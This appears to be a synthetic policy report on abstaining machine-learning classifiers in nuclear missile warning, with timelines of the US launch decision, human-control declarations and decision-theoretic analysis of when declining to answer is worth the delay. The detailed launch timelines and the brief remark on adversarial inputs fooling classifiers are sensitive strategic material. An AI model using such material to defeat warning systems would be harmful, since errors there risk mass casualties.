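# Abstaining classifiers in missile warning under launch-on-warning time limits

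## Launch on warning and classifiers that can decline to answer

Launch on warning is a nuclear posture under which a state keeps the option of firing its missiles after its sensors detect an attack and before the attacking warheads land. It leaves a watch team and a head of state minutes to judge whether a warning is real and decide how to respond. An abstaining classifier is a machine-learning system that sorts inputs into categories, such as "missile launch" and "no launch", and that may return no answer when its estimated risk of error is too high. Machine learning has begun to enter missile-warning software, where a classifier that could decline to answer might spare the watch team a confident mistake but might also delay them. No public experiment has tested such a classifier with a missile-warning crew, so the evidence comes from public records of warning systems, experiments in other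 fields, and calculation.

### Firing before the warheads land

US documents usually call launch on warning "launch under attack". During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, defined both terms as firing after detecting an attack and before the first warhead lands, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental publisher of declassified records. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of the posture, described a narrower usage inside the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. There, "launch under attack" meant that commanders had to wait for confirmation of an attack, though not for evidence of massive destruction. The alternative to both is ride-out, which means absorbing the first detonations and then deciding on retaliation.

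The United States adopted the option mainly because it feared losing its silos, whose fixed locations an enemy can target. In June 1959, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, briefed President Eisenhower on infrared sensors that would detect a Soviet launch early enough for American missiles to leave before Soviet warheads destroyed them. Harold Brown argued in 1970 that this prospect would make an attack on the missile fields risky and unattractive for Moscow, and as defense secretary under President Carter he supported writing launch under attack into the war plan. Planners also wanted to hit targets such as enemy missile bases and command centres as fast as possible.

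Officials objected to launch on warning from the beginning. In an Eisenhower-era study, the National Security Council's planning board pointed out that a president can recall bombers but not missiles, and judged it essential to avoid launching missiles on a false warning. William Odom, a White House aide, wrote in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that American silos were under attack, and that the retaliatory missiles would strike empty Soviet silos anyway. Both the United States and Russia received mistaken warnings of strategic attack, most famously at the North American air defence command on 9 November 1979. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning was deliberately ambiguous. The United States would not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would use it. An American president may therefore decline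 to launch on warning.

The National Security Archive reported in 2019 that successive US administrations had kept the option to launch on warning. George W. Bush as a candidate and Barack Obama as president both criticised high alert or prompt launch, but neither changed the posture. There is less evidence about Russia because Soviet and Russian strategy is largely undocumented. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to that strategy as Soviet warning systems improved, and President Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia plans a counterstrike on warning. Proposals to give up the posture raise separate questions about how much time a state needs.

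### What a warning classifier takes in and puts out

Satellites can detect a ballistic missile's hot exhaust plume in infrared light while its engines burn, and ground radars can later track the missile or its warheads once they rise above the horizon. US practice is to seek confirmation from both kinds of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology. In March 2025 the Space Force unit responsible for missile warning used three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar, according to a panel transcript, *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2025). *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the service has since retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, whose deployment in the early 1970s made launch on warning a practical possibility.

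Satellites in different orbits send data in standard message formats to the ground, where software fuses it. Colonel Robert Davis, who buys these sensors for the Space Force, told the panel that the messages feed three fusion engines, including the Space Force's own, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). The operator at the end of the chain must send out accurate information as fast as possible.

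A classifier in this chain might take as input the brightness, position and movement of an infrared spot over several seconds, or the positions and speeds in a radar track. It would output a label from a short list. The labels might distinguish a missile launch from a space launch, a fire or sunlight on cloud, or they might distinguish one type of missile from another. The classifier can fail through a false alarm (reporting an attack that is not happening) or a miss (failing to report one that is).

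### Low confidence, abstention and deferral

If a satellite registers a bright spot at the edge of a sunlit cloud bank, an ordinary classifier might return "launch, 0.55". Although the confidence score is low, the word "launch" still reaches the screen, and other software can act on it. An abstaining classifier would return no label for the same spot. A classifier that defers also sends the spot to a named analyst or a second system, which then needs enough time and data to determine whether it is a launch. Abstaining without deferring can leave nobody responsible for the event.

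An uncertainty flag on a warning display can accompany a classifier's answer or replace it. Operators may not be able to tell which, and so may not know whether the classifier has already assigned a label.

Abstaining classifiers commonly answer only when their confidence score clears a threshold chosen by the designer. This method can catch only errors that score below the threshold. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, noted that an adversary can feed neural networks altered data that they misidentify with high confidence. Such data would clear the threshold, and the classifier would give a wrong answer without flagging any doubt.

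Two quantities describe how an abstaining classifier behaves. Write f(x) for the label it would give to input x, y for the true label, and g(x) = 1 when it answers and 0 when it abstains. Then:

- Coverage is P(g(x) = 1), the share of cases on which it answers.
- The error rate on answered cases is P(f(x) ≠ y | g(x) = 1), the share of those answers that are wrong.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if the score is any good it lowers the error rate as well.

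In an invented example, a classifier is tested on 200 events, 196 harmless and 4 missile launches. If it must label every event, it gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 10%. With an abstention threshold, it answers 150 and gets 3 wrong, so its coverage is 75% and its error rate on answered cases is 2%. The other 17 errors were among the 50 events it now declines to label. If an analyst labels those 50 and gets 5 wrong, the classifier and analyst together make 8 errors in 200, or 4%. If the analyst is too busy to look, the classifier's error rate on answered cases is still 2%, but a quarter of the events have no label.

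The 2% error rate also doesn't show which events the classifier got wrong. If all 4 launches are among the 50 events on which it abstained, its 3 errors are false alarms and the rate gives no information about misses. If one of the 3 errors is a real launch labeled "harmless", the error rate is still 2%, but the classifier has missed one launch in four, and no analyst will check that event because the classifier did not abstain. Real warning data is even more lopsided, since no state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. Engineers can measure performance on test flights, space launches, regional wars and simulations, but must extrapolate from these to a nuclear attack.

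### The question a classifier can abstain on

In warning assessment, the watch team and its commanders judge whether a detected event is an attack. In the United States, this ends in a confidence report, which states no, medium or high confidence that the event is an attack. The launch decision is the head of state's choice of whether to order the use of nuclear weapons. A classifier can abstain only on the assessment, or on a smaller question within it such as the type of a missile, because those questions have true answers that sensor data can help determine. Whether to retaliate has no true label that a designer could train a system to predict.

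When the classifier declines to answer, the launch decision remains, and so does its deadline, the last minute at which forces can carry out an order before the warheads arrive. Flight time sets that deadline. The default action is what happens if nobody has decided by then. In the United States, a launch needs a presidential order, so a president who is still waiting for a clearer assessment when the deadline passes has in effect chosen ride-out.

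### Machine learning in missile warning as of late 2026

Nuclear operations have used automation for decades. Horowitz and colleagues distinguished the older systems, which follow if-then rules written by experts, from machine learning, which derives its rules from data. In 2019 they considered machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, and thought risk-averse bureaucracies were unlikely to adopt it early.

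Adoption seems to have come sooner than that in the software that processes sensor signals. On 23 September 2025 the Space Force formally accepted a new version of FORGE for the squadron that operates from Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, according to *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025). An executive of SciTec, the contractor, said that the version had "AI/ML throughout the stack" and detected more and stealthier threats sooner. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it doesn't specify which functions use learned models or how often they err. It does suggest that abstention might matter for faint events, because a more sensitive system detects more of them, and more will be borderline unless the system has become equally better at telling them apart.

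Other public evidence is vaguer still. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, says early-warning sensors already use "simpler forms of AI" but does not name a system. In March 2026, the Space Force's acquisition arm, Space Systems Command, set out a three-level plan for artificial intelligence (Edwards, 2026, *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*). The command's own account, *The Guardian's Edge*, says tools at the most specialised level "could include" an application to help missile-warning operators identify the type of missile they are tracking, which describes a possible application rather than a fielded system.

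The closest thing to a public specification is a September 2026 request for bids from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the unit wants software that fuses video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and intelligence reports into a current picture of space and missile threats. The software should deliver results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two, and produce "confidence-scored alerts" that can feed analysts, people supervising an automated process, or a fully automated process. In the terms above, this is a request for scores, with no reported requirement that the software be able to withhold an alert's label or send the case to a particular person. The project covers space and missile threats in general, and the public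 description does not tie it to the strategic warning on which a president would act.

No abstaining classifier for strategic missile warning is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the United States classifies much of how its warning software works, and vendors who advertise sensitivity have little reason to advertise the cases their products leave unanswered. Because of the same secrecy, outsiders lack the numbers they would need to judge such a classifier, above all its coverage and its separate rates of false alarms and misses.

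### What governments have promised about human control

Governments have been more specific about who decides to launch than about who assesses the warning. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, brings together the main declarations. On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers only the launch decision. India's delegate also said at the UN on 19 October 2026 that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

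American law concerns a later step. The Federation of American Scientists memo quotes section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, a statement of policy that any use of artificial intelligence should preserve the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when forces carry out a president's decisions on nuclear use. The quoted principle does not mention the information that led to those decisions.

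The French and British formula is broader. Both governments describe it as long-standing policy to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Warning assessment directly informs a launch decision, so on a plain reading the policy covers it. It is less clear how much involvement the policy requires, and an officer who only watches a classifier's output might count as involved.

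Resolution 80/23 has the widest scope. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use artificial intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists memo includes early warning in these systems, and on that reading the demand also covers warning software. In softer language, the Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use on their own. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the resolution was the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of artificial intelligence in nuclear command.

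The resolution is not binding, and the states with nuclear weapons did not support it. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) noted in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained, so China must have abstained. Opposing the resolution did not mean supporting automated launch, since Washington, London and Paris had all made declarations of their own. Russia's position is less clear because it opposed the resolution and the preamble cites no Russian declaration alongside the other four.

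The difference between these texts matters for the events that an abstaining classifier labels itself. In the invented example, an analyst judged 50 events, which fits the spirit of all the declarations. The classifier labeled the other 150, possibly marking a launch "harmless", and a promise that covers only the launch decision does not require anyone to have looked at them.

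## Where the minutes go between detection and a launch order

A missile launched from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. For American missiles to leave before the warheads land, the watch teams, the president and the launch crews must all finish their work within that time. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out how they would divide it. Blair counts minutes from the Russian launch, H, so H+4 is four minutes after launch. He cites no documents for these times, which probably rest on his service as a launch officer and his later research on the command system.

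### Blair's schedule

The table below lists Blair's steps. This report adds the row from H+1 to H+4 and the last column, because Blair did not list that interval separately or discuss classifiers.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What a classifier could touch |
|---|---|---|
| H | Russia launches its missiles | Nothing |
| H+1 | US infrared satellites detect the hot plumes and send the data to the warning teams | Telling a plume from other sources of heat or light |
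| H+1 to H+4 | Warning teams study the satellite data | Number and type of missiles, direction of flight |
| H+4 | Teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear missile threat; their commanders get a first briefing | The evidence behind the report |
| H+4 to H+9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect advisers | Nothing |
| H+9 to H+10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one | Nothing |
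| H+10 to H+15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight; teams confirm the attack and computers update the predicted targets | Sorting radar tracks |
| H+10 to H+17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult advisers | The updates only |
| H+17 to H+17.5 | The president gives the Pentagon a decision and proves their identity with codes | Nothing |
| H+18 to H+20 | The Pentagon writes and sends the launch order | Nothing |
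| H+20 to H+22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals | Nothing |
| H+22 to H+27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Nothing |
| H+27 to H+30 | The first Russian warheads detonate | Nothing |

The time needed to carry out a launch order determines how late the president can decide. On Blair's figures, the president chooses at H+17 and the last land-based missile leaves ten minutes later, at H+27, just as the first warheads may be arriving. The launches take five minutes, so if the missiles leave at a steady rate, a decision one minute late would leave about a fifth of them in their silos at H+27, and a decision five minutes late would leave all of them there. Some of those might still escape, since the first detonations could come as late as H+30.

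Only the silo-based missiles face this deadline. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing between H+35 and H+40, after the first detonations, and bombers based in the United States attack eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch.

### The report that brings in the president

Warning teams at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace defence command, and at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, must report their confidence at H+4. A report of medium or high confidence triggers a call to the president, and a report of no confidence does not. As Blair described it, the scale has no "low" grade, so a team with weak evidence must choose between not alerting the president and starting a call that could end in a launch order a quarter of an hour later.

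Blair allowed up to five minutes for that call because it can take several routes. Officers in the Pentagon's war room may first ask the defence secretary for approval to notify the president. If they cannot reach the secretary, they can go straight to the president or to a White House contact such as the national security adviser. Strategic Command shares the duty, and its commander might phone the president directly. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and about ten other senior figures would also join if they could get on the line in time. Blair wrote that they sometimes fail to, in real events as well as exercises, and that those who join listen silently unless the president asks for their views.

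A partly declassified Strategic Command instruction on missile warning from 2011, which the command may since have replaced, supports the order of Blair's early steps (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). The instruction divides warning into detection (picking out an event from noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether the event threatens US interests) and notification (sending the results to command centres). NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America, and Strategic Command takes over if NORAD cannot. Hayes does not give the length of each step or the three confidence grades, so Blair remains the source for both.

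The warning system handles many more events than ever reach a president. Hayes relays an estimate that the crew at Buckley Space Force Base sees six to 20 missile launches in a quiet shift, and wars can produce hundreds in a day. He also cites a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis that tabulated officers' conference calls about possible threats. These calls became four times as common after the late 1970s, but only six of the events led to the more serious "threat assessment" call.

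*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes the checks that stop most events at this stage. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, produced the study after Congress asked how to give presidents more time. Human analysts interpret the sensor data and weigh it against the international situation. The rule of dual phenomenology requires two kinds of sensor to agree. Officers then hold a conference to compare independent sources, and they can end it without involving the president if the warning turns out to be false. According to the study, officials correctly identified every past false missile warning before it reached a presidential decision on nuclear use. This record is reassuring, but it comes largely from peacetime, when analysts can cite the absence of a crisis as a reason to doubt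 a warning.

### How long the president has

Blair's schedule gives the president seven minutes to deliberate, from H+10 to H+17, or eight with the briefing from Strategic Command. If the first call gets through at H+4, the president will have known about the threat for 13 minutes by the time of the decision. Other published estimates range from two minutes to twelve.

The highest of these estimates of the president's decision time is "at most twelve minutes", a 2012 figure from a commission of Global Zero, the disarmament group that also published Blair's timeline. Brown and Lewis quoted it in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. Brown and Lewis also took a flight time of just under 30 minutes and subtracted the time needed to launch, which they put at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves 18 to 28 minutes for the warning and the decision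 together. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's estimate that year of at most 10 minutes for the president. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimate of less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, left the president with "at best 2-3 minutes".

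Much of this spread comes from what each figure includes. The estimate of less than 10 minutes includes listening to the briefing. Lewis counted only the time for weighing options, after officers have determined that an attack is under way and considered whether it is a false alarm. On Blair's schedule, radars confirm the attack between H+10 and H+15, so a president who began weighing options only after that confirmation would have two to seven minutes left before H+17. The low end of that range is close to Lewis's figure, though Lewis may have calculated it differently.

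The time needed to launch is also in dispute. War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, reported that planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves at most 25 minutes of a 30-minute flight for everything before it, whereas Brown and Lewis allowed two. Older estimates differed by much more. In a Cold War study published by the National Security Archive, analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas estimated that launch crews needed 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order, plus four to decode messages and transmit the launch command. If they had been right, a president would have had to decide by H+15 to launch even the first missile before the end of a 30-minute flight. Blair told the archive that they were mistaken and that crews in the early 1970s needed three minutes at most. A 1975 RAND study estimated that American land-based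 Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

These estimates are not fully independent. The Congressional Research Service took its launch times from Blair, Lewis worked on both the twelve-minute paper and the two-to-three-minute timeline, and Global Zero published both Blair's schedule and the source of the highest figure. All the estimates rely on open sources, and the government keeps the actual step times secret. Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 experts, including current and former officials, and added a classified annex, but their public text refers only to a limited number of minutes. Outsiders can be fairly confident that a president would have less than 15 minutes, but much less confident about whether the time to think would be closer to three minutes or ten.

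### Minutes in one scenario, hours or days in others

The half-hour schedule describes one kind of attack. Chambers and colleagues separated "highly constrained" windows, which last minutes, from "constrained" windows, which last hours or a few days. They identified three situations in which a president might want to use nuclear weapons quickly. In the first, an enemy has made a limited nuclear strike in a regional war, and the pressure to respond builds over hours or days with no fixed deadline. In the second, the president wants to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy can use them, and clear intelligence of an imminent launch could shrink the window to minutes or hours. In the third, American missiles or command systems are under attack, and the president has minutes. They called the third situation the most dangerous and the least likely.

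Even an attack on the silos creates strong time pressure only if it is massive and seems likely to succeed. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can move to other bases if there is enough warning. If an enemy aimed at only a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of land-based missiles as well as its submarines and bombers, so it would have little reason to hurry. The number of incoming missiles therefore affects the schedule almost as much as whether they are real, and a classifier that reported "missile launch" without a count would leave out much of what the president needs.

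The study also questioned the picture of a single march from warning to launch. It divided the process into three phases:

1. Situation assessment, in which people work out what is happening.
2. Development and evaluation of courses of action, in which planners and advisers prepare responses and the president considers them.
3. Direction of the force, in which the president's order travels to the crews.

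According to the paper, officials would in practice move back and forth between the first two phases, because a clearer view of the attack changes which responses make sense. The paper also stresses that a nuclear strike is not the presumed outcome, and that a president can always keep gathering information or choose something else.

Timelines that run straight to a launch should also include the president's options to ask for a better assessment or to wait, though these change the minutes less than it might seem. In a large attack on the silos, asking for a better assessment uses part of the same seven minutes the president has to deliberate. Waiting means accepting the loss of silo-based missiles. The Congressional Research Service notes that American war plans probably contain delayed responses alongside prompt ones, and that prompt launch may no longer dominate them as it did in the Cold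 War.

### Missiles launched close to shore

Submarines can launch missiles from much closer to their targets than any Russian silo can. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles launched near the American coast might arrive in roughly 15 minutes, about half the time they would take from a Russian silo.

Blair's timeline doesn't cover this attack, but his step lengths allow a rough estimate. He allowed ten minutes from the president's decision to the departure of the last land-based missile. If the warheads reach the silos 15 minutes after launch, the president would have to decide within the first five. The first confidence report would take four of those, leaving one minute for notification, briefing and deliberation. A president willing to get only the first missiles away could decide as late as H+10, but the initial briefing ends then in Blair's schedule, so there would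 still be no time to deliberate. This estimate assumes that nobody can shorten the steps. The flight time could also be somewhat longer than 15 minutes, since the silos lie far inland.

Pentagon officials reached a similar conclusion about command systems in 1981, in a report that the National Security Archive later published. They considered an attack on forces already on high alert and found only 3.5 minutes between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on command, control and communications systems. They concluded that no combination of systems and procedures could complete the assessment, decision and transmission of orders in that time. On Blair's schedule, the first confidence report would not yet be due. The finding concerns Soviet submarines and the equipment of the time. The Reagan administration then pushed to improve the command system.

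Cruise missiles could remove the warning period. They fly low and under power the whole way, and their engines give off much less heat than a ballistic missile's rockets. Blair thought that stealthy Russian cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets. Chambers and colleagues wrote that American warning radars and satellites are poorly placed to detect and identify cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles. Where decision time was concerned, they worried most about such weapons being aimed at national leaders. A classifier cannot abstain on a missile that no sensor has registered, so its output would be the same as on a day with no attack.

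### Russian and Chinese warning times

Russian leaders probably have less time than American ones. Postol (2022), a physicist who studies missile warning, estimated that they get a quarter to a third as much warning. For missiles launched from American submarines, he estimated that Russian radar would give about seven to eight minutes of warning. He also concluded from the orbits of Russia's newest warning satellites that Moscow has given up trying to watch the whole globe for launches. If so, radar might provide both the first sign of a submarine attack and the confirmation.

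Launching would take up part of those seven or eight minutes. In a document published by the National Security Archive, the Carter White House reported intelligence that up to 70 percent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Soviet nuclear forces, gave the archive a similar figure of two and a half to three minutes. If Russian missiles still need about three minutes, four or five would remain to detect and assess the attack, reach the president and get a decision. If a Russian crew took as long over its first report as Blair allowed the Americans, it would use up almost all of that time. But the Soviet figures are more than 40 years old, and Russia does not publish its procedures.

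Soviet planners also prepared for an attack that left leaders no time to order a launch. Brown and Lewis describe Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union deployed in 1985. Its rockets carried electronics instead of warheads and would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles after an American strike. A leader who trusted such a system would have less reason to launch on warning, because those missiles could still retaliate if the command posts were destroyed.

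China has only recently begun to build the means to launch on warning. In 2020 a former Chinese officer claimed that the country could detect a nuclear attack and counterattack within minutes, before the missiles landed (The Japan Times, 2020). Outside experts took the remark as a sign that the warning system might be complete. In a seminar notice, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security described adopting such a capability as a major departure from decades of Chinese policy. In December 2025 the Pentagon assessed that China uses infrared satellites and several large radars to detect intercontinental missiles and enable a counterstrike before they detonate (Richter and Tom, 2026, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*).

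These accounts describe China's capability without giving a schedule in minutes. Richter and Tom offer evidence that suggests Chinese planners want to save time. A research director in the Rocket Force, the service that operates China's land-based missiles, earned praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found that the writers worried mainly about misses, an emphasis American military analysts did not share.

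Richter and Tom also doubt that China requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor. Chinese researchers have worked on models that combine satellite and radar data into one assessment, which can make it hard to trace a warning back to either source. A single classifier in such a system could influence both of the confirmations that were meant to be independent. Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy prevents a confident judgment about whether China has this requirement, and that combining data does not by itself rule out a separate check.

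### The minutes available to a classifier

In the American schedule, satellite data arrives at H+1 and the first confidence report is due at H+4. That leaves about three minutes for the classifier's first task, and the watch team needs part of that time to read the output, check it and agree on a confidence grade. Blair measured both times from launch, so if the satellites detected the missiles late, either the three minutes would shrink or the report would be delayed.

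The evidence available in those minutes is also incomplete. According to Blair, a Russian missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes, and a ballistic missile's destination is not settled until they stop. At H+3 a classifier might recognise a large missile's plume quite reliably but still be unable to predict where the missile will land. Faster software would help only a little, because the flight time limits the whole schedule. Chambers and colleagues judged that even a perfect detection capability would gain "only additional seconds or minutes".

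Radar gives the first independent check on what the satellites saw. Blair put radar detection of missiles launched from Russia between H+10 and H+15, when they are in mid-flight. The president's first briefing has normally ended by then. This seems to conflict with Chambers and colleagues' account that a signal must satisfy dual phenomenology before officers assess it as a viable threat. Both accounts can be right if the report at H+4 is provisional, with officers alerting the president on satellite evidence and confirming the attack during the deliberation. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would probably cross a radar's horizon sooner. In the land-based attack that Blair described, however, radar evidence comes six to eleven minutes after the first report is due, too late to settle any doubt that a classifier raises before H+4.

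## When declining to answer is worth the time it costs

Declining to label an event helps only if an analyst or a second sensor then supplies evidence that changes the answer while people can still act on it. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how likely an attack is, how harmful each kind of error would be, how much the next observation would help, and when it will arrive. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how to weigh these quantities, mostly for uses very different from missile warning.

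### Chow's rule

The simplest version of the problem has no clock. Let p be the probability that an event is an attack, given everything the sensors have registered so far. A false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and a correct answer costs nothing. Abstaining costs a fixed amount d, which covers the analyst's time and the lack of an answer. The classifier then has three options:

- "Attack" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F.
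- "No attack" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pM.
- Abstaining costs d.

Abstaining is cheapest when d is below both of the other costs. The condition d < pM means that p must exceed d/M, and the condition d < (1 − p)F means that p must be less than 1 − d/F. The classifier should therefore abstain when

d/M < p < 1 − d/F.

If a miss and a false alarm each carry a loss of 1 and abstaining carries a loss of 0.1, abstaining has the lowest expected loss when the probability of attack is between 10% and 90%. If a miss carries a loss of 10 instead, the lower limit falls to 1%, because at that probability answering "no attack" has an expected loss of 0.1, the same as abstaining.

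As d rises, the band narrows. Its ends meet when d/M = 1 − d/F, or d = FM/(F + M), and above that value the classifier should always answer. When F and M are both 1, the limit is 1/2, the average loss from tossing a coin. When one is 10 and the other is 1, the limit is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for a pattern-recognition system that may "reject" an input, the older word for abstaining, and derived a general relation between how often such a system rejects and how often it errs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the cost-based approach and gives its general form, that a classifier abstains whenever the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting.

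### Adding a deadline

Chow's rule treats d as a fixed price, but in missile warning the price of abstaining changes from minute to minute. Suppose that new observations arrive in steps, and that step T is the last one at which anybody can act. At each earlier step the classifier can answer or wait. Waiting costs c for the delay, plus the expected cost after the next observation, averaged over the results it might bring. If V_t(p) is the lowest expected cost from step t onward, and p′ is the probability of attack after the next observation, then

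V_t(p) = min{ (1 − p)F, pM, c + E[V_{t+1}(p′)] }.

The expected loss at each step depends on the expected loss at the next, so the calculation has to start at the deadline and work backward. At step T, waiting is no longer possible, so V_T(p) is the smaller of (1 − p)F and pM. That gives the expected loss from waiting at step T − 1, and so on back to the first step. The last term in the formula corresponds to Chow's d and combines the penalty for waiting one more step with the expected loss from the errors that would remain after it.

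Abstaining at the deadline has the same effect as giving one of the two answers, because the default action follows if nobody has decided by then. In the United States the default is ride-out, so the missiles stay in their silos as they would if the classifier had answered "no attack", and the expected loss is the same pM. In a state whose default was to launch, abstaining would have the same effect as answering "attack". A designer who lets a classifier abstain at the last step has therefore chosen an answer, perhaps without comparing the expected losses of the two.

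### One radar, three sets of costs

The numbers in this example are invented. A satellite report leaves the probability of attack at 0.5, and a radar will report next. The radar detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases where there is no attack. For simplicity, suppose the president launches if the classifier answers "attack" and rides out any attack if it answers "no attack". F is the penalty for launching at a state that has not attacked, and M is the penalty for losing silo-based missiles that could have escaped. Both start at 1.

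Without the radar, either answer has an expected cost of 0.50. With it, there are four possible outcomes:

- There is an attack and the radar detects it: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.
- There is an attack and the radar misses it: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.
- There is no attack and the radar gives a false alarm: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.
- There is no attack and the radar reports nothing: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495.

A detection raises the probability of attack to 0.475/0.48, or about 99%, and no detection lowers it to 0.025/0.52, or about 5%. The classifier should follow the radar, which gives it an error probability of 0.025 + 0.005 = 0.03. The table repeats the calculation for unequal costs.

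| False alarm costs | Miss costs | Best answer now | Expected cost now | Expected cost with radar | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Either | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1 | "No attack" | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 10 | "Attack" | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.245 |

Waiting is a mistake if the delay adds more expected loss than waiting otherwise removes. The reduction is smallest when a miss is assigned a loss of 10, because the radar still misses 5% of attacks.

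If the radar data arrive after the deadline, waiting saves nothing, and the expected cost stays at 0.50 as long as somebody gives the best available answer in time. If nobody does, the default action takes effect. Under a default of ride-out, the expected cost is still 0.50 when a miss costs 1, but it is 0.5 × 10 = 5 when a miss costs 10. In that second case, if the data arrive in time with probability q, waiting has an expected cost of 0.255q + 5(1 − q), which is below 0.50 only when q is above about 95%. A state that fears misses most would need to be almost certain that the data will arrive in time, or have somebody ready to answer without them.

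Under Blair's schedule, each minute of delay after H+17 leaves about a fifth of the silo-based missiles behind. This matters only when the attack is real and the radar detects it, so each minute adds 0.475 × M/5 to the expected loss. When both errors are weighted 1, waiting for the radar is worthwhile until almost five minutes after H+17. The limit is about four and a half minutes when a false alarm is weighted 10, and about 15 seconds when a miss is weighted 10. Waiting before H+17 loses no missiles, but it may use up time in which the president could deliberate.

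Waiting for a single observation is also pointless if that observation cannot change the answer. When both errors have a loss of 1, this radar can change the answer only if the probability of attack starts between about 1% and 95%. In peacetime, a satellite report might leave that probability at 0.1%. A radar detection would then raise it to only about 9%, so "no attack" would still be the better answer. A second, independent detection would raise it to about 90%. A classifier that looked only one step ahead would not wait for the first radar, although waiting for both would cut the expected loss by about four fifths.

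### Algorithms that choose when to answer

Computer scientists study this problem as early classification of time series, or labeling a sequence of measurements before all of it has arrived. An older statistical method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, adds up evidence until it crosses one of two thresholds, which the designer sets from the tolerable rates of false alarms and misses. Its basic form assumes that the measurements are independent and come from one fixed distribution, which poorly describes an exhaust plume that brightens and moves as a missile climbs.

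Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Early Classification of Time Series Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) and learned from complete past sequences instead. The user supplies separate cost functions for errors and delay. At each step, the algorithm finds groups of past sequences that resemble the incoming one and uses the classifier's record on those groups to estimate the cost of answering at every later step. It answers now only if no later step has a lower estimated cost. In their experiments on real data sets, these forward-looking algorithms beat a strong competitor that considered only the evidence available so far.

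Hatami and Chira (2013) turned Chow's reject option into a decision to wait in *Classifiers With a Reject Option for Early Time-Series Classification*. The first stage of their electronic nose, which identifies gases, sees a short slice of the sensor signal and either labels the gas or passes the case to the next stage, which sees more of the signal. Their rejection cost covers both lost time and the lack of an output. With an error cost of 1, they noted that rejection is never worthwhile when its cost exceeds 1/2, the limit derived above. Their system abstains when two classifiers disagree. This resembles dual phenomenology, but the two classifiers read the same signal, so one misleading input could make both wrong.

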